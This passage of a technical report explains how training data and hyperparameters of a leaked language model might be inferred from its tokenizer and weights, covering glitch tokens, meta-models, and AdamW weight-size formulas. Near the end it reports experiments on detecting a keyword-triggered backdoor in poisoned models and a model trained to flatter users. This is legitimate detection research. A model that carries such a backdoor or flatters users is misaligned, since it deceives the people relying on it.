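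Hayase and colleagues noticed another clue to the size of the sample. About halfway down the merge lists of SentencePiece tokenizers, tokens begin to appear in groups ordered from short to long, because the software breaks exact ties by length. Ties become rarer as the sample grows, so the frequency of these groups could show roughly how much text the developer used. The researchers have not turned this into a working measurement.

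### Tokens the model hardly saw

A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's also affects the weights. If a string was common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's, the vocabulary includes a token that the model hardly learned to use. These tokens, known as glitch tokens, can make a model produce nonsense. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is in GPT-2's vocabulary.

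Land and Bartolo showed how to find these tokens from the weights. In most models, which have separate embedding and output matrices, a token's row in the embedding matrix gets useful updates only when the token appears in the training text. If it never appears, the row stays near its initial values or shrinks under weight decay, a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero at each step. A very small norm (the row's length as a vector) is therefore a sign that the token rarely appeared in the training text.

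The output matrix changes in a different way, because at each step the model learns to give a lower score to every token that is not the right answer. Tokens that are never right all get much the same push, so their rows end up pointing in similar directions. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved slots, to get a reference vector u. They then calculate how far each row e points away from it:

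distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A distance near zero suggests an unused token. This measure also works for models that use one matrix for both purposes, but the analyst must already know some unused tokens.

Land and Bartolo found that both measures track how often each token appeared in the training data of OLMo 1.7, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI for which token counts are available. The relationship holds from tokens the model never saw to the most common ones. They then prompted the models to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. This last step requires querying the models, but an analyst who only wants a ranked list can skip it.

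| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Trained on the same dataset as the model | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | OpenAI's own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Llama 2 70B | Taken from LLaMA | 32 of 639 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4's, with many tokens added | 2,450 of 2,966 |

OLMo has almost 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX, although their tokenizers are nearly the same. So a large number of these tokens is a good sign that a developer borrowed the tokenizer or changed the training data after building it. The tokens also show which kinds of text are missing from the training data. In GPT-2 they include fragments of Reddit usernames, and in Llama 2 they include long words from languages other than English.

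The norm is less useful under some weight decay settings. OLMo's first version used no weight decay, so unused rows did not shrink, and the analysis had to rely on the output matrix. In GPT-NeoX, decay affected only the rows in use at each step, so the norms of unused rows were low but not near zero. Someone with a leaked model wouldn't know these settings and would have to compare suspicious rows with those of reserved tokens.

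Under-trained tokens also gave outsiders a way to test Mistral's account of Miqu, which was that the company had retrained Llama 2. Land and Bartolo prompted Mistral's paid Medium model and found that it couldn't repeat strings that Llama 2 models typically fail on, which fits that account. An analyst with Miqu's files could also look for the same under-trained tokens directly in the weights.

### The odd tokens in gpt-oss

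OpenAI has said little about its training data. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the data for its 2025 open models as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. According to the online model card, *gpt-oss*, the tokenizer extends GPT-4o's with tokens for a new chat format. GPT-5 also uses GPT-4o's vocabulary, so the published gpt-oss weights could help outsiders find tokens worth testing on GPT-5.

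*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis posted online in September 2025, combined the weights with queries.

| Step | Evidence used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the norm of every embedding row | Weights | About 936 rows have norms near 2 |
| List the rows with the highest norms | Weights and tokenizer | Words from code and reasoning, with norms up to 247 |
| List the highest norms among non-English tokens | Weights and tokenizer | Gambling and adult phrases in Chinese, and words in Abkhaz and other languages |
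| Ask five OpenAI models to translate about 50 of the Chinese tokens | Queries | The models recognise some and fail on many |
| Compare the answers with search results on GitHub | Queries and web searches | A correlation of 0.45 |

The rows with very low norms probably belong to tokens that never appeared in training, and reserved slots are obvious candidates. The analysis attributes the low norms to weight decay. A commenter objected that this assumes a particular kind of weight decay and separate embedding and output matrices. The gpt-oss files do contain two separate matrices, but OpenAI has not said whether it used weight decay on the embeddings, so the rows might just be close to their initial values.

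The meaning of the high norms is much less clear. According to the analysis, words such as "code" and "accordingly" might stand out because OpenAI finished training with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, or because training generally changes the tokens used in reasoning more than others. The norm alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the same commenter noted that many factors affect it.

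The Chinese tokens are the most puzzling. They have some of the highest norms, although under-trained tokens should have low ones, and the models still fail to translate many of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such phrases appear repeatedly in the web pages used for the first stage of training but not in later stages. That might explain both the high norms and the failed translations, but nobody has tested it on gpt-oss.

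The evidence that GPT-5 was trained on adult phrases comes from the queries. All five models correctly translated one token, meaning roughly "watch explicit videos for free", in at least two of four attempts. A model could hardly do this without having seen the token, so the phrase was very probably in the training data. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that a phrase was absent, because a model may see a phrase a few times without learning what it means.

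None of this shows that OpenAI trained on adult websites. The phrases that models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, where people keep lists of words to block and spammers create pages. OpenAI could have filtered out adult websites and still picked up the phrases from those lists. The correlation could also arise because the phrases are more common across the internet.

### What a developer could remove

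A developer could delete the file paths from a SentencePiece file without harm, because the tokenizer doesn't need them to split text. Hiding the merge order is harder, because the developer then needs another way to split text. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) ran a 7-billion-weight Qwen2 model without its merge list. Their simplest replacement takes the longest token that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on the rest. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test rose from 65.6% to 70.5%, but Czech-to-English translation got worse.

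Deleting the merge list isn't enough, though. The program usually numbers tokens in the order it creates them, and Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the merges from a vocabulary in that order. To hide the order, the developer would also have to shuffle the numbers and rearrange the rows of the embedding and output matrices to match. This would not affect how the model works, but it would leave in the rare tokens that Jain and colleagues use to detect websites.

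Trimming rare tokens helps only partly. After Jain and colleagues removed every token below a minimum count, an analyst who knew about the trimming could still rank websites correctly about 76% of the time. A much higher minimum reduced this to 59%, close to chance, but it removed about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. A smaller vocabulary splits text into more pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. Limiting how much each website could contribute worked well for a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens but poorly for one of 200,000.

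The most thorough solution is to train a new tokenizer on public text, so that its merges reveal nothing private. The developer has to do this before training the model, because each embedding row belongs to a particular token. The public text would also need to resemble the private data, or the new tokenizer would have more under-trained tokens, which would show where the two differ.

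## Can a meta-model predict training settings from weight statistics?

A tokenizer file gives clues about a developer's data but not about the optimizer, learning rate or batch size. Any traces of those settings in a leaked model are in the weights. To find them, researchers train a second model, called a meta-model, to predict facts about other models from their weights. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024), much of this work has tried to recover either training hyperparameters or test performance. It succeeds on small image networks whose settings vary widely. Studies of language models have mostly predicted other things, such as which data a model learned from, so the evidence that meta-models can recover a large model's settings is still weak.

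### How the method works

A training run turns settings into weights. The analyst wants to go in the other direction, from weights to settings, and since no general formula does that, the usual approach is to learn the relationship from examples:

1. Draw a random combination of settings for each of several thousand small networks.
2. Train the networks and keep a record of the settings.
3. Compute the same statistics for every network, such as the mean and variance of each layer's weights.
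4. Fit a meta-model that predicts the settings from the statistics, using most of the networks.
5. Test it on the networks left out.

The simplest meta-model is a linear classifier. To identify the optimizer, for example, it computes a score for each candidate k,

score(k) = bₖ + aₖ₁s₁ + aₖ₂s₂ + … + aₖₙsₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the statistics and the other numbers come from fitting. It then picks the candidate with the highest score.

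The random draws in step 1 are important. Without them, every network trained with one optimizer might also be large, and the meta-model could appear to identify the optimizer when it had only learned to recognise large networks.

Step 5 can also go wrong if the test networks are too similar to those the meta-model was trained on. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues, 2020) identified this risk in an earlier study that trained three networks with each combination of settings, changing only the random seed. The three behaved almost identically, so a meta-model that had seen one could get the other two right by recognising a near-copy. Unterthiner and colleagues therefore trained only one network per combination.

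### Sixteen thousand image networks

In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained 16,000 small networks to sort images into ten classes. For 13,000 of them, they drew all twelve settings at random, including five that describe the architecture. The remaining 3,000 shared one architecture with 92,868 weights and varied only in the other seven settings. After discarding networks that had learned little, the researchers had 1,758 fixed-architecture networks for fitting meta-models and 880 for testing them.

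They compared two main kinds of meta-model. One was a linear classifier that used 480 statistics: the mean, variance, skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) and five percentiles for each type of weight in each layer, and the same measures for the differences between neighbouring weights. The other was a deep network that read all 92,868 weights in order. It had about 11 million weights, over a hundred times as many as each network it examined.

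| Setting | Options | Chance of a correct guess | Deep meta-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5 datasets | 20% | Fairly accurate |
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | 33% | Fairly accurate |
| Activation function | 4 functions | 25% | Fairly accurate |
| Initial values | 4 methods | 25% | Fairly accurate |
| Random changes to the images | On or off | 50% | Fairly accurate |
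| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 or 256 | 25% | Inaccurate |
| Learning rate | Anything from 0.0002 to 0.005 | – | Not classified |

Eilertsen and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't list the values, so the last column is based on their written description. They were surprised that the linear classifier predicted the image dataset, optimizer and activation function nearly as well as the deep network did.

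The meta-models, which predict one of a fixed set of options, did not cover the learning rate, the only setting on a continuous scale. This is the most disappointing gap, because a rival would probably want the learning rate more than most of the other settings. The failure on batch size is also discouraging, because the largest option was eight times the smallest and the networks were otherwise very similar.

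The statistics the linear classifier relied on give some idea of how settings leave traces. To identify the training images, it mostly used extreme differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer, where the filters detect edges. For the optimizer, it used the biases of the convolutional layers, which are numbers the network adds after multiplying by a matrix. For the activation function, it used running averages that a step called batch normalisation stores in the file. Traces of the initial values were spread over the whole network.

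LLaMA lacks the two tensor types that were so useful for predicting the optimizer and the activation function, since its layers have no biases and its normalisation method stores no running averages. But when Eilertsen and colleagues deleted both types from the networks in a preliminary experiment, the deep meta-models did about as well as before. The large matrices evidently hold much of the same information, though it is harder to extract with simple statistics.

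A meta-model can also predict training settings from only part of a network. The researchers trained other meta-models on runs of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, taken from random positions in networks of many different shapes. The initial values were the easiest setting to recognise from these fragments, followed by the activation function and the optimizer.

A large caveat to these results is that some of the options were very far apart. One initialization method drew random weights with a standard deviation of 1. Two others used Glorot's method, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.09 for a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. It is easy to spot a network whose weights started about eleven times larger. Developers of language models choose between much closer options, such as 0.02 and a value a few times smaller.

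The choice of initial values also had the greatest effect on how well the networks learned. A meta-model might therefore identify a bad setting partly from signs of poor training. Competent developers avoid bad settings, so their models would show fewer of these signs.

### Predicting accuracy

Unterthiner and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy instead of its training settings. They trained 120,000 networks, 30,000 on each of four image datasets, varying the optimizer, learning rate, initial weights, activation function, amount of training data and two settings that limit overfitting. All the networks had the same four-layer architecture with 4,970 weights. For each dataset, the researchers fitted meta-models to half of the networks and tested them on the other half.

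They measured success with R², which compares a meta-model's errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average)

A perfect meta-model scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the best type of meta-model scored as follows.

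| Input to the meta-model | Numbers per network | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics of all the weights together | 7 | 0.914 |
| The last layer's weights | 170 | 0.969 |
| All the weights | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Seven statistics for each layer's weights and biases | 56 | 0.984 |

The seven statistics are the mean, the variance, the minimum, the maximum and the three quartiles. These 56 numbers predict accuracy better than the full set of weights they summarise. A nearly linear meta-model scored only 0.727 with the same numbers, so the relationship isn't simple. The best results came from a large collection of decision trees.

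Some of this success comes from an easy task, telling working networks apart from the many that had learned nothing and scored about 10%, the same as guessing. An analyst with a leaked language model has little use for such a prediction, since running the model on a test gives its accuracy directly. The experiment is relevant here mainly because it shows how much a few crude statistics reveal about the outcome of training.

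### The permutation problem

In that experiment, predictions from the full set of weights were worse than predictions from the statistics, possibly because a network can store its neurons in any order, so very different files can describe the same function. This problem affects all meta-models.

Take a network with one input x and two neurons. It computes v₁g(w₁x) + v₂g(w₂x), where g is a fixed function such as SiLU. If w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1, v₁ = 5 and v₂ = 2, the file contains 3, −1, 5, 2. Swapping the neurons gives −1, 3, 2, 5. The output is exactly the same, but a meta-model that reads the numbers in order receives two quite different inputs. One feed-forward layer of GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons, which the file could list in about 10⁹³⁸¹ orders. The order is an accident of the random initial values, so a given position in one file has no particular counterpart in another. (The same problem complicates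 tests of whether one model descends from another.)

Means, variances and percentiles of the weights stay the same when neurons are reordered, so a meta-model can use them without accounting for neuron order. But they discard all information about which neuron connects to which.

Attention layers have a further freedom that does affect the statistics. In a plain attention layer, only the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix matters. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, write the change as

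W_q → W_q G and W_k → W_k (G⁻¹)ᵀ

where G is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel in the product. Rotary positions allow fewer choices of G because the rotation comes between the two matrices, but doubling the queries and halving the keys still works. A developer worried about leaks could rescale matrices in this way and so spoil some of the statistics without changing the model's answers.

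Starting in 2021, Konstantin Schürholt and colleagues trained a transformer to compress a network's weights into a short code, instead of choosing statistics by hand. They gave it no information about the training settings, and trained it on reordered copies of the same network so that it learned to give them similar codes. A simple meta-model could then predict hyperparameters and accuracy from the code. Their 2024 method, SANE, can process larger networks because it cuts the weights into a sequence of small pieces and handles part of the sequence at a time, much as a language model handles text. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the field that has grown from this work.

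Wolanowsky and colleagues design their meta-model so that reordering a transformer's neurons cannot change the meta-model's answer. They turn the transformer into a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a line between two points, and the points have no order. Extra points and lines group the numbers that belong to one attention head and link each token's embedding to its row in the output matrix. A fuller version of the graph also accounts for the ways the query and key matrices can change together without affecting the transformer's output. The same meta-model can process transformers of different depths and widths.

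### Small transformers and adapters

Wolanowsky and colleagues tested their method on two new collections of small transformers that read text one character at a time. They predicted the mixture of texts in a model's training data, whether someone had fine-tuned the model, and which weights the fine-tuning had changed. Compared with earlier graph methods, theirs reduced the error in predicting the mixture by 25% and halved the error in finding the changed weights. They measured the mixture error by KL divergence, which quantifies how much two sets of proportions differ. They describe these tasks as small-scale stand-ins for questions about real models.

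All of this concerns a model's training data and what happened to the model afterwards. The researchers used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, so the collections can't show whether those settings can be inferred from a transformer's weights.

Adapters, small sets of weights that change how an existing model behaves, allow experiments on much larger models. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices, UVᵀ, to a large matrix of the original model. Training changes only U and V, so it is practical to make thousands of adapters for one model.

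*Learning on LoRAs* (2024) describes 2,000 adapters for Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The researchers trained each adapter to answer science questions, using a random subset of 19 sources and random hyperparameters. They then trained several meta-models on the adapters' weights.

| Predicted fact | Plain network reading U and V | Best meta-model |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out questions during fine-tuning | R² 0.113 | R² 0.999 |
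| Accuracy on a science test | R² 0.107 | R² 0.987 |
| Whether each source was in the training data | 51.6% correct | 62.5% correct |

The plain network failed because U and V have the same freedom as queries and keys, so many different pairs give the same product. A meta-model that received only the singular values of each product got the near-perfect score in the first row. These values measure the size of the adapter's change, which was enough to predict how well the adapter had learned. They helped little in identifying the sources, where the same meta-model scored 55.1%, close to chance.

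Training data was easier to infer from adapters for an image generator. The best meta-model predicted which of ten kinds of object were in the training pictures with 90.4% accuracy. A meta-model that used singular values predicted the number of kinds correctly for 73.1% of the adapters, but it was poor at identifying which kinds they were.

These experiments are fairly close to the case where a company fine-tunes a public model and the result leaks. An analyst can subtract the public weights and study the difference, and could also make thousands of reference adapters from the same public model. Miqu is less promising because Mistral's retraining changed Llama 2 much more than an adapter would, and rounding to five bits would obscure the smaller changes.

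### Why large language models are harder

Building a reference collection this large would be impractical for a large model trained from scratch. Eilertsen and colleagues used 1,758 networks for fitting. Meta trained the largest LLaMA in 21 days, so repeating that run 1,758 times on the same chips would take about a century.

An analyst could collect published models instead, but there are far fewer of them than statistics per model. Eight statistics for each of LLaMA-7B's 291 tensors make 2,328 numbers. With only a few dozen models whose settings are public, a linear meta-model could match every known learning rate exactly by coincidence and then fail on the next model.

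Many developers also don't publish their settings, and those who do don't choose them at random. Meta's two larger LLaMA models, for example, had a lower learning rate than the two smaller ones, so a meta-model fitted to those four could "predict" the learning rate from the width alone. A convincing test would have to leave out all of one developer's models, fit the meta-model to the rest, and then predict the settings of the models left out.

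Small transformers are the obvious substitute, since an analyst can train thousands of them with random settings. But weight statistics also change with model size, for reasons unrelated to the settings the analyst wants to predict. For instance, wider layers usually start with smaller random weights. Encouragingly, Unterthiner and colleagues found that meta-models fitted to their tiny networks could rank much larger image networks by accuracy fairly well. But even a perfect ranking of models by learning rate would not give any model's learning rate, unless the analyst already knew it for some of the models nearby in the ranking.

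It also isn't always clear which value a meta-model should predict. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's learning rate fell by a factor of ten during training, so the target could be the peak, the final value or the whole schedule. Later stages also change the weights. Miqu went through Meta's training, Mistral's retraining, further training as an assistant and quantisation. Each stage had its own settings, and none of the collections described here contains a network with a similar history.

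Eilertsen and colleagues also applied their meta-models to copies of each network saved at twenty points in training. The initialisation method became harder to recognise as training went on, especially in the first few layers and the last ones. Large language models train for far longer, over hundreds of thousands of updates, which might weaken this trace further but strengthen the traces of settings that act at every step, such as weight decay.

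The settings may still be recoverable despite these obstacles. Small reference models might well be enough to identify a binary choice that strongly affects the weights. For some optimizers, theory gives formulas that link the size of the weights to the learning rate, so no reference collection is needed. Batch size looks like the least promising target, because the meta-models predicted it poorly even in small networks with the same architecture.

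### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, four researchers at MIT used a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, instead of training a meta-model. They gave it the weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that Astra, given 17,253 raw weights and no tools, concluded with 99% confidence that one network played the game Breakout.

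The reading experiments in *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) were rather small. Astra identified all four game-playing networks and all three image generators. It also named the training language of three small text models in all six attempts, though with a stated confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. In a harder test, Astra had to pick out a language model trained to flatter its users. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights, and succeeded only after the researchers gave it the model's attention patterns.

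Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra read the raw numbers of the game networks and image generators directly, but used Python to analyse the text models. In the experiment that attracted the most attention, Astra edited a small Qwen model to stop it repeating itself. This also involved using Python and running the model.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts, but fell to chance when they shuffled the numbers within each matrix. Shuffling a matrix doesn't change its mean, variance or percentiles, so it would have preserved all 56 statistics that worked so well for Unterthiner and colleagues. Astra was therefore using the arrangement of the weights, not the statistics that have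 revealed training settings in other work.

Most of the information the meta-model used was in the first layer. The games took place on a 10 by 10 grid, and each input to the network stood for one kind of object in one cell. If an object never appears in a cell during training, the weights for that input get no updates and keep their small initial values. A person can also see where objects appeared by plotting the sizes of these weights. In a language model, embedding rows for tokens that never appeared in training stay near their initial values for the same reason.

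Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three new games. Astra worked out the layout of each game but mostly missed the rules. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. An earlier network for the same game had trained for only ten million steps and used six of the holes, and Astra found those six. Astra could therefore identify which parts of the game the network had learned, which depends partly on how long the network trained, but the researchers did not ask it to estimate the length of training.

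*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reaches a similar view. The study tested a language model on image networks with few helpful labels, naming the three colour channels but not the classes. It concludes that the model combined arithmetic on nearby weights with prior expectations, and did not trace how information flows through the network.

The test that came closest to the history of a real language model used pairs of models with 190 million weights each. One model in each pair had learned to produce gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra had to identify that model by reading the files as text, without running any code.

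| Altered model | Correct answers | Probability of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |

In the easier case, Astra found that a few rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model and seemingly untouched ones in the other. This was correct evidence about the data, but Astra wrongly identified those tokens as the trigger. In the harder case, one model was the other plus some extra training. Astra often identified this relationship but could rarely tell which model came later, so it is a long way from recovering a learning rate schedule.

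None of these experiments tested whether Astra could predict an optimizer, a learning rate or a batch size. The first benchmark in this area, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), has no category for such questions either. Its 42 tasks cover reading, repairing, writing and compressing networks, and recognising impossible edits. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 on the full set. The tasks include language models of up to 7 billion weights, which the best systems couldn't yet repair, though they could read small networks.

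A leaked model would be too large to fit in a prompt. LLaMA-7B has about 390,000 times as many weights as the Breakout network. A language model would have to write programs that summarise the tensors, as a human analyst does, and it would have the same shortage of reference models. It could still save a lot of work, for example by training small transformers with known settings and checking which statistics change with each setting. A first test could use the 16,000 networks that Eilertsen and colleagues published, along with their code for training more.

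## What do weight sizes and spectra say about the optimizer and training stages?

For AdamW, the optimizer used to train most of today's language models, a short calculation predicts how large the finished weights should be, given the learning rate and weight decay. An analyst can try to work backwards from the weights' size to those two settings, without training a meta-model on thousands of example networks.

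### How AdamW sets the size of the weights

Each AdamW step shrinks a weight w slightly and then moves it to reduce the prediction error:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and u is the update. A gradient measures how the error changes with a weight. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so the updates have a typical size of about 1 whether the gradients are large or small.

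Suppose the updates are random, unrelated to each other or to the current weight. Squaring both sides and averaging over many weights gives

average w² after the step = (1 − ηλ)² × (average w² before it) + η²

The growth, η², is the same at every step, while the shrinkage is proportional to w². Small weights therefore grow and large ones shrink until the two effects cancel. This happens when the average of w² is η² / (2ηλ − η²λ²). The second term in the denominator is negligible because ηλ is tiny, so the root-mean-square (RMS) weight settles at about

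√(η / 2λ)

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the result is √0.0015, or about 0.039. The learning rate is LLaMA-7B's peak value, and *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical weight decay for language models.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives the same result for a whole vector of C weights, whose length settles at √(ηC/2λ). It also accounts for momentum, AdamW's averaging of recent gradients. At the usual momentum setting of 0.9, a single update has an RMS of only about 0.23, but consecutive updates are correlated because each gradient contributes to many of them, and its contributions add up to about 1. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) includes this correlation explicitly in a longer formula, which reduces to √(η/2λ) when ηλ is small.

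Wen and colleagues also tested the prediction by training two models, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The formula gives sizes of 0.071 and 0.141. In the layer they plotted, the query and key matrices of the second model were about twice as large, although the two models had almost the same training loss throughout.

### From the size back to the settings

The size of the weights determines only the ratio of the learning rate to the weight decay. An RMS of 0.039 implies a ratio of 0.003, which fits a learning rate of 0.0003 with a weight decay of 0.1, but also 0.0006 with 0.2, or 0.00015 with 0.05. If the developer used the common weight decay of 0.1, the learning rate was 0.0003, but that weight decay is a guess.

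Models that perform alike may still have weights of different sizes. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, trained models with 164 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens. After enough steps, runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay (ηλ) had nearly identical loss curves, even when their learning rates differed by a factor of eight. The formula predicts that the weights in two such runs would differ in size by the same factor.

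A leak of several training checkpoints could also reveal the product ηλ, which together with the ratio determines both η and λ. Under the same assumptions, the cosine similarity between two checkpoints n steps apart (1 if their weights point in the same direction) is about (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. For the settings in the example, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would have a similarity of 0.970.

Even then, the meaning of "weight decay" depends on the software. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. PyTorch multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, while the original AdamW multiplied them by 1 − λ. A developer could report the same training run's weight decay as 0.1 in the first version or 0.00003 in the second. The equilibrium size in the second version is η/√(2λ).

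Developers may also keep the weight size constant on purpose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a search that changes the learning rate and weight decay together so that the predicted size stays the same, which reduces the number of trial runs. When the learning rate doubles, the weight decay quadruples. In a model tuned this way, the weight size would not reveal which of the tested pairs of learning rate and weight decay the developers chose.

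### Schedules and short runs

The formula assumes a constant learning rate, but developers almost always lower it during training. LLaMA-7B's rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003 over about 250,000 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, the equilibrium size falls from 0.039 to 0.012, but the weights shrink more slowly. Closing most of the gap takes roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 17,000 at the peak rate and 170,000 at the final rate.

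Applying the averaging formula step by step to such a schedule gives a final RMS of about 0.022. An analyst who assumed the weights were at equilibrium would infer a ratio of about 0.001, which is a third of the true ratio at the schedule's peak and three times the true ratio at its end. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi saw this lag in an image network, whose weights fell out of equilibrium late in training. Wen and colleagues found that the attention matrices in a language model with 1.2 billion weights grew as the learning rate rose, then shrank as it fell.

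In a short run, weight decay may hardly matter. Without it, the average of w² grows by η² at each step, so a run with a learning rate of 0.0003 would reach an RMS of 0.039 after about 17,000 steps and then keep growing. Li and colleagues found that runs with very large batches, which took only about 12,500 steps, depended on the learning rate and hardly at all on weight decay. An analyst therefore needs a rough step count before using the formula.

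The weight sizes in a finished assistant mostly reflect pretraining rather than later tuning. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the weights would need about 500,000 steps to approach a new equilibrium, and tuning usually takes far fewer.

### A test on Pythia

EleutherAI published many training checkpoints for Pythia, its family of open models. In *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics*, Ding (2026) measured the weights of the published models and of a Pythia-style model that Ding trained from scratch. Ding lists a peak learning rate of 0.001, falling to 0.0001, and a weight decay of 0.01 for both the new model and the published 70-million-weight model.

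The table compares Ding's measurements with the results of applying the averaging formula step by step with those settings. Ding reports the published model's weight size as the scale of a fitted curve, which is the RMS divided by about 1.23.

| Model | Step | Predicted RMS | Measured RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's own | 5,000 | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| Ding's own | 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Ding's own | 20,000 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
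| Published Pythia-70M | 143,000 | 0.16 | 0.027 |

The prediction is very close for Ding's own model but about six times too large for the published one. The equilibrium formula gives 0.071 for the published model at the final learning rate, which is somewhat closer but still far off.

Batch size might explain part of the gap. Ding used about 12,000 tokens per update, and EleutherAI used about 2 million. The larger batch makes the gradients less noisy, so the assumption of random updates is less realistic. If successive updates partly cancel, the weights grow more slowly.

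Ding suggests that the data matters too, because varied text could pull the weights in conflicting directions. When Ding continued training the published model on Wikipedia articles with the same optimizer settings, the weights grew to 2.6 times their starting size. But raising the learning rate back to its peak would make the weights grow on any data, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

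A different weight decay would also explain most of the gap. With the more common value of 0.1, the step-by-step calculation gives 0.033 for the published model, close to the measured 0.027. That isn't evidence that Ding's figure is wrong, but the figure is worth checking against EleutherAI's configuration files. An analyst with a leaked model could similarly find a convincing match with the wrong settings.

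Ding found that during early growth, updates that pointed the same way as the weights accounted for 88–94% of all the forces on the weights' size, and calls this effect the learning signal. But momentum would produce nearly the same effect with random gradients, because each update repeats part of the previous ones. In Wen and colleagues' formulas, this repetition accounts for 18/19 of the growth, or about 95%, when momentum is 0.9.

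Ding's measurements also rule out a single correction factor. At the end of training, the fitted scale was 0.22 times √(η/λ) in the published model and 1.51 times in another run with a weight decay of 0.2. Applying one run's factor to the other would make the estimate of η/λ wrong by a factor of almost 50. Kosson and Welborn's team similarly warn that their own version of the formula does not accurately predict weight sizes in real training, although the sizes often settle near the equilibrium.

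Consecutive checkpoints would provide much better evidence. Ding points out that the change between two consecutive steps gives the exact update if the learning rate η and weight decay λ are known. A thief who also had the optimizer state could instead solve for these two settings, since each weight gives an equation with the same two unknowns, η and ηλ. The thief would rarely need to, because PyTorch's optimizer files normally list both.

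Some new methods remove the size clue. Wen and colleagues propose Hyperball, which resets each attention and feed-forward matrix to its initial size after every step. In their tests on models of up to 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text to match Hyperball combined with the Muon optimizer, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. The initial RMS is 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, or 0.0156 for 4,096 inputs. If all such matrices in a leaked model had almost exactly this RMS, an analyst could suspect a fixed-size method but could not infer anything about the learning rate from their size.

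### Singular values and the Muon optimizer

The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values, from largest to smallest. In a steep spectrum a few directions dominate, and in a flat one many directions contribute about equally.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) uses two common measures of flatness. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. The SVD entropy is −Σ p log p divided by the logarithm of the number of singular values, where each p is one squared value divided by the sum of all of them. Dividing by the logarithm keeps the entropy between 0 and 1.

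| Four singular values | Stable rank | SVD entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1.67 | 0.74 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 1 |

Muon is an optimizer from 2024 that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Like AdamW, it keeps a running average of gradients, but it sets all the singular values of that average to about 1 before updating the weights. If the average has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon changes the matrix about equally in all three directions. AdamW rescales each entry of the average separately, which leaves the directions unequal. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) explains that AdamW has to build up a matrix over many steps that each cover few directions, whereas Muon can cover all of them in one step.

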